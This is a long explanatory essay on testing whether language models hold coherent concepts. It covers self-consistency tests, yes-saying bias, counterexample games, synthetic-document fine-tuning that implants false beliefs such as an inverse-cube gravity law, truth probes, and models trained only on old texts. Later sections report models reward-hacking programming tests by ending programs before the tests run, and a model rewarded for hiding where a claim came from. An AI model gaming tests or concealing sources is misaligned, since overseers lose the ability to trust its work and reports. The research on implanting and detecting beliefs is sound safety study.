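|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, sound reason | 83 | 0.66 |
| Correct answer, wrong reason | 79 | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 90 | 0.79 |
| Correct answer, incomplete reason | 46 | −0.08 |
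| An example | 94 | 0.89 |
| A non-example | 83 | 0.67 |
| An example and attributes that it has | 89 | 0.78 |
| An example and attributes, at least one of which it lacks | 96 | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | 80 | 0.60 |
| A list of properties that the concept reliably has | 89 | 0.77 |

The models nearly always recognised their own examples, even though the prompt asked them to avoid textbook cases. They did worse on lists, perhaps because one doubtful item is enough to make a whole list fail. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line in a football stadium as an example and listed attributes such as "frequently observed" and "strategically important", but later denied that the line had all of them. This failure may be due more to the vagueness of "frequently observed" than to the concept being tested.

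Stability in the repeated tests averaged 0.923. It was slightly higher for results in which the model usually agreed with itself (0.933) than for those in which it usually disagreed (0.876), so a single rejection is somewhat weaker evidence than a single acceptance.

The scores leave out some of the cases where an alternative concept would be most likely to appear. When a model got the original multiple-choice question wrong, the researchers excluded that case, reasoning that the model had not shown basic competence. This makes sense for measuring reliability, but a model that consistently applied a wrong rule would often get the original question wrong too.

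### The consistency dilemma

In Mancoridis and Hitzig's study, the more self-consistent models also made more of the physician-validated medical mistakes, a pattern the researchers call the consistency dilemma. Yet a developer might well prefer a self-consistent model, because many automated systems have a model check its own work, and the check is hard to interpret if the model applies a different standard the second time.

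The mistakes come from Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. They had language models play patients and doctors, used other models to find the doctors' mistakes, and turned each mistake into a short scenario. They kept the scenarios in which GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro made the mistake, and medical experts confirmed 211 distinct ones. In one, a patient's seizures have gone from monthly to once or twice a week. A model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the patient needed to be seen or speak to a neurologist that day. Failure rates were high because Proniakin and colleagues kept only scenarios that had already led a model to make the mistake. GPT-5.2 avoided 53 per cent of the mistakes and GPT-4o only 15 per cent, as graded by a language model.

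Mancoridis and Hitzig sorted the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as "triage" and "hypertension". For each model and concept, they compared the share of the concept's mistakes that the model made with its adjusted self-consistency, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient for self-consistency was 1.116, so a score 0.2 higher, say 0.8 instead of 0.6, goes with 25 per cent higher odds of making a mistake. A model that made 70 per cent of the mistakes at the lower score would be expected to make about 74 per cent at the higher one.

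The data don't support one natural explanation, that a model with a wrong idea makes a mistake and then misses it because it checks its work using the same idea. If that were so, each model should make more mistakes on the concepts about which it is most self-consistent. When the researchers compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.66), though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest link.

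The evidence for the dilemma therefore comes from differences between a few models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the researchers could include it in the medical analysis, which seems to leave nine. Models differ in many ways besides self-consistency, such as age, size and training, and any of these could affect both numbers.

The result also depends heavily on the test with incomplete reasons. Without it, the coefficient falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant after allowing for the small number of models. The models also did slightly worse than chance on this test, and its instructions may be part of the reason. Their example of an incomplete reason is for a question about which of 9, 10, 11 and 12 is prime, and it says that only 11 isn't divisible by 2 or 3. But this rules out the other three numbers, so anyone who knows that one option must be right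 can work out the answer.

Thoroughness might explain the pattern. A model that habitually explains itself in full may find it hard to write an incomplete reason. If it wrote a complete one instead and correctly judged it to be complete, the test would count this as an inconsistency. The same habit would make the model less likely to leave a warning out of its medical advice. Thorough models would look less self-consistent and make fewer medical mistakes, even if self-consistency did no harm. Nobody seems to have tested this.

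Independent evidence supports a more modest claim, that models can be consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) distinguishes errors that a model repeats every time from errors that vary between attempts. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated errors or more. An interviewer might hope to find alternative concepts among the repeated errors, although a model can also repeat a wrong fact. Repeated errors often differ between models, so a second model may detect errors that the first one misses.

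### Do some models just say yes?

In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" counts as the consistent answer. Even for non-examples, the question is whether the text is an *invalid* example. A model that said yes to everything would therefore get a perfect score on all ten. The adjustment for chance wouldn't correct for this, because it assumes that a model without a concept answers at random. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated self-consistency from a tendency to agree.

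This tendency could explain the dilemma. A model that endorses whatever it reads might also agree with a patient who thinks their chest pain is only anxiety. Such a model would appear self-consistent and also make more medical mistakes.

GPT-4o's results give some reason for suspicion. It was the least coherent model in the 2025 study, where half the correct answers were "no", but it scored almost perfectly on several of the later tests, where "yes" was always the consistent answer. The prompts and concepts had also changed, so this is only a hint.

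A tendency to say "yes" doesn't explain every result. Mistral Large confirmed that its non-examples were invalid only 28 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to find fault, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no". It confirmed the attributes it had listed for its own example only 39 per cent of the time, and when it had deliberately included a false attribute, it said every time that something was wrong.

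Models can also lean towards disagreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models thousands of questions about legal texts, either as a choice between two descriptions or as a yes-or-no question about the first. People tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests, but in English all five models tended to disagree. GPT-4o rejected the first description 70 per cent more often when it had to answer yes or no than when it chose between two. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

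Braun's figures seem to count against his conclusion that the models were biased towards the word "no". When offered both descriptions, GPT-4o chose the first 2,129 times. If it had been consistent, it would have answered "no" as many times when asked whether it *disagreed* with the first description, but it did so only 1,476 times. All five models answered "no" to this question less often than their earlier choices implied. They seem to have rejected the description whether that meant answering "yes" or "no". Alternatively, they may have favoured it when offered both because it came first.

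The remedy for yes-saying is to pair each question with one that has the opposite correct answer. Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency*, asked models simple questions, such as whether books are used for school. At first, the right answer was always yes, and some small models outscored larger ones by saying yes to nearly everything. The researchers then paired each true statement with a false one and gave both equal weight. An interviewer could apply this remedy to a model's own examples by asking in one session whether a text is a valid example and in another whether it is an invalid one.

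Sahu and colleagues used "conceptual consistency" to mean how well a model's background knowledge predicts its other answers, not whether the model agrees with itself. For example, a model that knows that trees grow on mountains but not on tundra should be more likely to know whether a mountain's peak rises above the tree line. They found that background knowledge was somewhat predictive, and generally more so in larger models, the largest of which had 66 billion parameters.

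In *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) asked models clusters of questions instead of having them produce examples. The questions in a cluster should all get the same answer, such as whether a surgeon is a medical specialist and whether every surgeon is one. A mixture of yes and no is inconsistent, whichever answer is right. They also made up ten workplace policies and asked which kinds of doctor each one covered. The best of nine openly available models gave both right and wrong answers on four of the ten.

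Some of these inconsistencies are debatable. One model did not rule out that a children's orthopaedic surgeon might also work in infection control. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues accept that the answer is technically correct, but they counted it as inconsistent because the model had simply answered no to many similar questions.

### Slips in production

A model may reject its own example because it made a mistake when writing it and detects the mistake when judging it. Such mistakes may account for a larger share of disagreements as models improve. *UQ* (2025), a study of how models handle very hard questions, found that models' ability to judge answers grows faster than their ability to produce them.

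Developers can also train for agreement. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) describes a method that brings the answers a model prefers to give closer to the answers it accepts. The method first corrects for some answers being more common than others. For example, someone asked to name a bird is more likely to say "robin" than "ostrich", but accepts both as birds. This is consistent, but an interviewer who relied on the person's own examples might never hear about ostriches.

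One way to avoid relying on a model's opinion of its own work is to have it write its rule as a computer program. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) did this with puzzles in which the solver looks at pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In separate sessions, they asked five models to write the rule as a program, sort correct pairs from incorrect ones, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a result. Other programs checked the answers.

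GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 84 to 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles. But each of the five models passed all five new tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. Some of this drop is expected, since a model with a 90 per cent chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time if its failures were unrelated. The more relevant finding is that the models often contradicted their own program, even when the program was correct.

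So newer models also fail to apply rules that they can state exactly, though some of these failures may be slips rather than signs of a second, conflicting rule. Beger and colleagues mostly used settings that limited the models to short reasoning, which may have led to more slips. Results on individual puzzles also varied a good deal between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both.

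### The counterexample game

Philosophers test concepts more aggressively. One person proposes a definition, another looks for a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play this game with 20 everyday concepts, including "friend", "game", "expert" and "to lie". A philosopher wrote the opening definitions. One defined a game as an activity done for fun, and a model gave the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game.

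Some matches lasted 50 rounds, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash taking turns at random. The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Their accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped improving. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48 to 9 per cent. Letting the models see the earlier rounds made little difference.

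In shorter matches, Opus played both sides. The researchers split its definitions into separate requirements and tracked which ones remained. Giving up resentment stayed part of "to forgive" in almost every match. But the requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds. If an interviewer had asked Opus to define "expert" and then argued with it, the answer would have depended on when the interviewer stopped.

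This doesn't show that Opus's concept of an expert was changing. The instructions required the model to revise the definition after every counterexample, even a bad one, so some of the changes were forced. A better test would be to ask the model to judge the same set of possible experts after every round. If the verdicts stayed the same while the definitions changed, the model would have a stable concept that it was struggling to put into words, as people often do.

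Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples that Opus had produced. On average, they accepted 32 per cent, while Opus itself accepted 60 per cent. In 96 of the 108 cases where a person and Opus disagreed, Opus accepted the counterexample and the person rejected it. For instance, four of the five people denied that make-believe without rules is a game, but Opus insisted that it is and appealed to developmental psychologists.

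## A model trained to believe a false law of gravity

Nobody has an independent record of what Claude Opus means by "expert", so there is no way to check whether arguing with it revealed its concept. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately giving a model a false idea and then seeing which questions reveal it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 claims, including one that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

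The researchers wanted to know whether developers can make a model believe something false, which could be useful in safety research. Most of the false claims they used are single facts, such as the result of a vote in Kansas. The gravity claim is closest to a concept because it is a rule that gives an answer for any two objects at any distance. Under Newton's law, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, where $G$ is a constant, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. Under the false law, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^3$, doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth. An interviewer who knows which law the model was trained on can look for it in the model's answers.

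### Documents, prompts and edits

The method that worked best is called synthetic document fine-tuning. It has four steps:

1. The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then ideas for individual documents.
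3. The language model writes the documents, each a few hundred words long, and then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, on the mixture.

They trained a separate copy of the model for each claim. The ordinary web pages help stop each copy from bringing up its claim in unrelated conversations.

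The descriptions are elaborate. One claim is that financial traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that fit the Fibonacci sequence. Its description includes an invented researcher called Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades, and a Swiss hedge fund that profited from the discovery. In the description of the gravity claim, Newton discovers the inverse-cube law and publishes it in 1687.

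When the researchers trained models only on paraphrases of the description, the models did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less when answering indirect ones. In this case, the gap between stating an idea and applying it came from the lack of variety in the training documents.

Slocum and colleagues compared this method with two others. One was a system prompt, which doesn't change the model's parameters. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes the specific parameters that link a subject to a fact about it. For example, it might change the temperature a model recommends for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

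AlphaEdit did badly throughout, but it was designed for simple links, such as the one between France and Paris. The researchers had to break each description into single sentences to use it. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, and longer sentences made the edits less precise. The poor results therefore don't show that editing parameters directly can never work.

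### The 24 claims

The researchers sorted their claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Claims |
|---|---|
| Egregious: conflicts with basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law; arithmetic gives different results in different places; cakes should bake at 450°F; code reviewers routinely skip anything below an "ignore below" comment; honeybees can fly at over 80 mph; the Berlin Wall was a Western hoax; lightning forms exact circles and triangles; New Zealand has a third main island; the Great Wall of China continues under the Pacific |
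| Subtle: technical and plausible at first sight | Bedrock would rise 15 metres a year after Antarctica's ice sheet collapsed; small children dream only in black and white; Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air; all large neural networks arrive at equivalent solutions; traders are drawn to Fibonacci ratios |
| Events before the model's training data ended | Estonia's government fell over military aid to Ukraine; a US panel unanimously backed the drug Relyvrio; the Jedek language died out; Kansas voters removed abortion protections; the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour |
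| Events after the training data ended | An uprising in Syria failed in December 2024; attackers shot Minnesota legislators; Finnish physicists announced a quantum theory of gravity; police detained Istanbul's mayor; President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariffs within days |

The last group is the least useful. The list describes some of these events, including the Minnesota shootings and the arrest in Istanbul, much as they happened, so it may mistakenly give the true version where the researchers implanted a false one. The researchers also picked surprising events, so even the untrained model tended to rate the false versions as more plausible.

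The probability that the untrained model gave to a false claim helped to predict whether it would believe the claim after training. The researchers measured this probability with multiple-choice questions that had one true and one false option. It accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well, so an interviewer shouldn't rely on a model's own account of what it finds plausible.

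### Using the idea

Slocum and colleagues first measured generality, meaning whether a model applies the claim where nobody has mentioned it. They used three kinds of question:

- **Tasks:** a model that had learned the cake claim had to write software for a smart oven.
- **Consequences:** it had to answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries.
- **Rough estimates:** it had to work out a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get.

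Models trained on the documents used their claims in all three, though less often in tasks when the claim was egregious. Models that had the claim only in their prompt also did this. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the two Fibonacci models gave almost the same answer, and both cited Marconi's research. An interviewer who saw only these answers could not have told which model was trained on the idea and which was following an instruction.

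The rough estimates are informative only if the model shows its working. In one example, the models estimated the tuition income from degrees that combine psychology and finance. The trained model estimated \$66 million. The prompted and edited models both estimated about \$23 million, although only the prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci claim.

### Defending the idea

The researchers next measured robustness, meaning whether a model keeps the claim under pressure. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had been "finetuned on something false" and to say what it actually believed. The model trained on the Kansas documents still answered that voters had approved the amendment. The prompted model changed its answer and correctly said that voters had defeated it.

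In another test, Claude argued against the claim over four turns. Models trained on the documents usually kept defending the claim, while prompted models often abandoned it. However, the published debate about Kansas is not a very hard test, because Claude argues mainly that a vote as close as 52 to 48 could not have had such immediate legal effects. An amendment that passes narrowly has still passed, so this argument gave the trained model no reason to back down.

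Evidence was more effective than argument at changing the models' answers. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models often abandoned their claims. But when the search returned the false account, the untrained model often accepted that too. The interviewer therefore learns mainly that a model defers to what it reads. The same problem arose when ChatGPT-3.5 gave up its answer about melting ice.

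Slocum and colleagues also implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens (pieces of words). Longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. In one case, it noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. The gravity claim was not among the six, so we don't know whether longer reasoning would have led the model back to Newton's law.

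### Reading the network's activity

A model might go along with a claim while internally representing it as false. To look for this, the researchers used linear probes. As a model processes a sentence, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as true if the total is above zero:

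$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b > 0$$

The $h$ values are the activations. Researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the formula correctly sorts sentences they have already labelled, then try it on new ones. The formula is too simple to compute much itself, so if it works on new sentences, the activations must already separate true from false fairly directly.

Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 true and false statements about what category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company. They then applied it to questions, such as which equation describes gravity, each followed by either the true or the false answer. They counted a claim as implanted only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

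Most claims passed the probe, apart from the most egregious ones. But claims that were only in the prompt also passed, even though prompted models readily abandoned them under pressure. The probe measures how a model represents a sentence in a particular context, and the prompt is part of that context. The result can't show on its own that the model would use the same idea in a different context.

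The researchers then designed a probe specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and left 20 other topics alone. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe caught most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

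The table summarises the results by method. The last two columns both refer to models trained on documents.

| Test | Prompt | Direct editing | Documents, more plausible claims | Documents, egregious claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, consequences, estimates | uses the claim | rarely uses it | uses it | uses it less in tasks |
| Told to doubt itself, or debated | often drops it | does poorly | mostly keeps it | drops some |
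| Asked to critique the claim | often rejects it | does poorly | mostly misses the error | often finds the error |
| Ordinary truth probe | mostly reads as true | does poorly | mostly reads as true | mixed |
| Probe built to catch falsehoods | caught | caught | several escape | caught |

The second probe might flag a claim even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on whether a claim sounded normal or unexpected. Including true claims implanted in the same way reduces this problem but may not remove it.

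Because of the same quirk, models often named the implanted claim when the researchers simply asked them whether they had any surprising beliefs. This question would work poorly for finding alternative concepts that a model had picked up from ordinary text, because nothing in that text would have marked them as surprising.

Another limitation is that a probe detects only the distinction it was trained to detect. An inverse-cube law is false but conceivable, whereas arithmetic that changes from place to place is impossible. When questioned, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, tends to call ordinary falsehoods contradictions. A truth probe doesn't properly separate conceivable falsehoods from impossible ones either, but a probe trained to detect impossibility does. The set of examples is small, but the result suggests that both an interview and a truth probe can miss a distinction that the network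 represents.

A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe found. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested this by shifting models' activations in the direction that their probes associated with truth. This reliably changed the models' behaviour, so the direction seems to matter, but the measures of coherence were only moderate.

### Two verdicts on the inverse-cube law

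The model trained on the gravity documents gave conflicting answers. It used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated this law, it correctly identified the law as false. An interviewer would therefore have reached different conclusions depending on which question they asked.

| If the interviewer asked the model only to | They would probably conclude that it had |
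|---|---|
| solve a problem about gravity | replaced Newton's law with the inverse-cube law |
| estimate the chances of finding distant planets | replaced Newton's law and connected the new law to other ideas |
| critique a text stating the inverse-cube law | learned Newton's law and no alternative |

The second row is based on a brief remark by Slocum and colleagues that implanted ideas about gravity affected estimates of this kind.

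The model would probably reject its own solutions, like the person who writes haikus by one rule and judges them by another. Yet each of its answers fits a simple law. Like the chemistry student Tajinder, it may have two ideas that it uses in different situations.

The critique question may also have prompted the answer. The researchers told the model that the text came from another model with some false beliefs and asked it to identify what was false. Piaget similarly objected to the question "What makes the sun move?" because it suggests that something does. A good control would be to ask the model the same thing about a text that states Newton's law. If it called that false too, it would be finding a fault because it had been told to expect one.

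The suggestion did not always work, though. Given the same request, the Kansas model raised a confused quibble about whether courts had blocked an abortion ban, but still said that the amendment had passed. Slocum and colleagues published transcripts of this case but not of the gravity case, so readers can't see how the gravity model explained its objection.

Its answers also don't show whether it had a coherent alternative concept or had only learned a new formula. Questions about planets would be a good test. If planets move in circles, the length of a planet's year is proportional to $r^{3/2}$ under Newton's law and to $r^2$ under the inverse-cube law, where $r$ is its distance from the sun. A planet four times as far from the sun as Earth would take 8 Earth years to complete an orbit under Newton's law and 16 under the inverse-cube law.

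An interviewer could then ask about Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the sun as Earth. The inverse-cube law gives Jupiter a year of about 27 Earth years, but its actual year is just under 12. A model that calculated 16 years for the imaginary planet but gave the memorized 12 for Jupiter would be applying the false law without having connected it to what it had already learned about the solar system.

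The false law also makes circular orbits unstable, so the slightest disturbance would send Earth spiralling into the sun or away from it. A model with a fully worked-out alternative would have to explain why this hasn't happened. Slocum and colleagues wrote such detailed descriptions partly to settle questions about the law's consequences, like how long Earth's year would be. When a model answers such a question, it may be repeating an explanation from its training, so an interviewer should ask about consequences that the description leaves out.

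However, the study's scoring could not have found a third rule. Another language model judged whether each answer better fitted a true description or a false one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers, including those with invented details that fitted neither. If the gravity model had worked out a compromise between the two laws, the answers showing it might have been discarded. The study shows which questions can be used to detect a known idea, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

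### Is the model pretending?

Some researchers doubt that tests like these measure belief. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one playing the part of a believer. The same doubt applies to a model asked to play a student with a misconception.

Slocum and colleagues tested the simplest version of this idea by telling a model that had not been trained on a false claim to pretend the claim was true. It did well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model dropped subtle claims and claims about events before the end of the training data much more often than the trained model. For these claims, at least, the trained model was doing something different from following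 an instruction to pretend. This is weaker evidence about the false law of gravity, because egregious claims were generally less robust.

Warning the models during training had surprisingly little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. This reduced belief in the egregious claims but hardly changed belief in the others. The model avoided adopting the claims only when the researchers trained it on conversations that included instructions to pretend, then removed those instructions before testing. It seems to have learned to pretend when asked, without learning the claim.

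An interviewer who only wants to predict a model's answers doesn't have to decide whether it sincerely believes anything. But it still matters whether the model is pretending, because an idea that depends on a role may disappear when the model stops playing it. The interviewer can check for this by asking the same questions in several contexts.

The researchers know what the documents contained but have to infer what the model learned from them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether fine-tuning has implanted a belief requires essentially the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model has one. When the gravity model rejects the inverse-cube law, the question may have failed to reveal the idea, or the training may never have fully implanted it.

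### Later studies of implanted ideas

Studies published in 2026 report mixed results. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) used the method at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and describe what they learned in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Their models could often recall an implanted fact when asked directly but did not use it in tasks. Making the documents more like the tasks improved the results. For example, a model updating a TypeScript program was more likely to use an implanted fact about European regulation if the documents had mentioned TypeScript.

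This is less encouraging than the original results on generality, though the researchers used different models and facts. It also means an interviewer who finds an idea in one kind of task can't assume it will appear in others.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, repeated several of the tests on Qwen3-8B with 25 new claims. They also used the Jacobian lens, which translates a network's activations into words, to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were common when the original model processed a false claim, but much rarer in a model trained on that claim. They still appeared when the trained model processed other false claims. This is some evidence that the training changed more than the model's answers.

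The model may also have changed too much. Models trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) recommends checking that a model has kept its unrelated beliefs as well as acquired the new one. Otherwise, an interviewer might mistake general confusion for part of an alternative framework.

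Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to train one model to believe whatever claim appeared in a special part of its prompt. At first, the model often mentioned that the claim came from the prompt, so they rewarded it for leaving this out. They acknowledge that this makes the test harder to trust, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the source without believing the claim any more than before.

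*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) presents the most serious challenge. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests, for example by ending a program before the tests run, can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that this kind of cheating is acceptable can prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by using about 56,000 documents to implant that idea beforehand in Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in most of the original experiments.

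Training on the documents succeeded by the usual tests. The model expressed the idea, used it in related contexts and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. Putting the same idea in a prompt during training did protect the model.

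The model may still have had the idea, since nobody knows for certain that a deeply held idea would have protected it. But the result shows that two models can give similar answers about an idea and still learn different things from later training. Interviews can detect this difference only if they take place both before and after the training.

Jose and Stastny had more success when they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views. Models that learned to cheat then adopted those views. They think the method is better at creating new associations than overriding old ones. This would explain the gravity model's conflicting answers, because fine-tuning added the inverse-cube law without erasing Newton's. A model trained only on texts from before 1687 would have had no Newtonian law to override.

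## Models that answer from an earlier century

Several groups have trained language models only on old texts, so these models have no later physics to override. Their answers can differ from modern ones on many subjects at once, without a researcher having to invent the differences. An interviewer can also check the answers against what people of the period wrote.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* why their team at the University of Zurich trained such models instead of asking an ordinary chatbot to imagine the past. A historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed, and a model trained on accounts of that war has the same hindsight. They argue that no prompt fully removes this hindsight. Naming a year in the prompt doesn't seem to be enough. *ChronoCulture* (2026) compared six modern models with surveys taken at different times and found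 that the models' predictions for different years were too close together.

The Zurich models, called Ranke-4B, come in versions with different cut-off dates. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model, TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a third, Talkie. The table gives the size of each. The Ranke figures come from *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents its own models, trained on Polish text from before 1918.

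| Model | Texts up to | Training text (tokens) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Talkie | 1930 | 260 billion | 13 billion |

Almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and trial records. Talkie's makers also used newspapers, patents and case law. They used nothing published after 1930 because later works are still in copyright in the United States.

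Göttlich and colleagues say that their models reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably than prompted models, but their article gives no figures. The other two models have been tested more.

### Later knowledge in old texts

A cut-off date reliably excludes later text only if the documents are dated correctly. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960. Talkie's makers used a classifier to catch such cases, but Talkie could still name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws, with two of the dates wrong.

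In one of its leaks, TypewriterLM correctly answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to a probable source in the training text, a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The series began in 1882, and the library's records gave only that date.

To test for leaks more broadly, Luo and colleagues measured how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events. If the model assigns probability $P$ to a description that is $n$ bytes long (a byte is one letter or space in plain English), the surprise is

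$$\frac{-\log_2 P}{n}$$

TypewriterLM's average surprise was 1.235 for events up to its cut-off and 1.604 for later ones. This is like giving each letter a probability of about 42 per cent before the cut-off and 33 per cent after it. A modern model's surprise changed little over the same centuries. But later events also involve unfamiliar names and inventions, so the rise in surprise doesn't rule out some leaked knowledge.

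Luo and colleagues therefore also asked each model to explain and date 1,744 events. To pass, an answer had to give the right year and add something true that was not in the question. A looser standard did not require the right year.

| Model | Events up to the cut-off: strict, looser (%) | Later events: strict, looser (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 34.5, 53.3 | 0.0, 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat training set | 6.2, 20.3 | 0.1, 0.6 |

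Talkie's result is fairly reassuring, because it could recall many of the events from before its cutoff and almost none of the later ones. TypewriterLM's result is less reassuring, because it failed the strict test on 94 per cent of the events from before its cutoff. Its training data could easily have included later events that it also failed to recall.

Neither test would detect modern opinions, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. A model could acquire these when developers train it to answer questions rather than just continue texts. Talkie's makers started with material from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then had Claude judge its replies. A model could learn modern manners from Claude's judgments without ever getting a date wrong. Luo and colleagues were stricter, building TypewriterLM's training replies from the words of passages written before 1914,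 plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

### Light and the ether

Even a model with no leaks might have only the style of its period, without a framework that commits it to particular answers. Style consists of vocabulary, spelling and turns of phrase, and a speaker can use it to say anything.

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light, like sound, needed something to travel through. They called it the ether. They regarded its existence as a necessity and modelled it as a rigid elastic solid, according to *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026). It is possible to work out why, and what else follows:

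1. Sunlight reaches the earth, so ether must fill the space between them.
2. Light also crosses a glass jar after a pump has removed the air, so the jar must still contain ether.
3. Light vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel. A gas can't carry such vibrations, because its layers slide past each other without springing back, so the ether must be more like a solid.
4. The planets nevertheless move through it without slowing down, which needs explaining. Lord Kelvin compared the ether to shoemaker's wax, which can vibrate like a solid but slowly gives way to steady pressure.
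5. The earth moves through the ether too, so the time light takes to travel a fixed distance and back should depend on the direction.

The last consequence is a small one. If the distance each way is $L$, light travels through the ether at speed $c$, and the earth moves at speed $v$, the round trip takes

$$\frac{2L/c}{1-v^2/c^2} \quad \text{along the earth's motion, and} \quad \frac{2L/c}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}} \quad \text{across it.}$$

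The earth orbits at about 30 kilometres a second and light travels at about 300,000, so the first trip should take longer by one part in 200 million. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and found no difference of that size. Believers in the ether had to explain why, and Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect.

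An interviewer can use these commitments to tell a framework from a style.

| Question | Ether framework | Modern physics in an old-fashioned style |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything left in the jar that light needs? | yes | no |
| Could light travel through a medium that behaved like a gas? | no, because of how light vibrates | it needs no medium |
| Should the earth's motion affect the timing of light? | yes, unless something hides the effect | no |

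A model that imitates only the style might write "luminiferous ether" in one answer and describe the jar as perfectly empty in the next. The questions about the jar and the gas are better than "What is the ether?", because a model could answer that one by copying a definition from an old encyclopedia.

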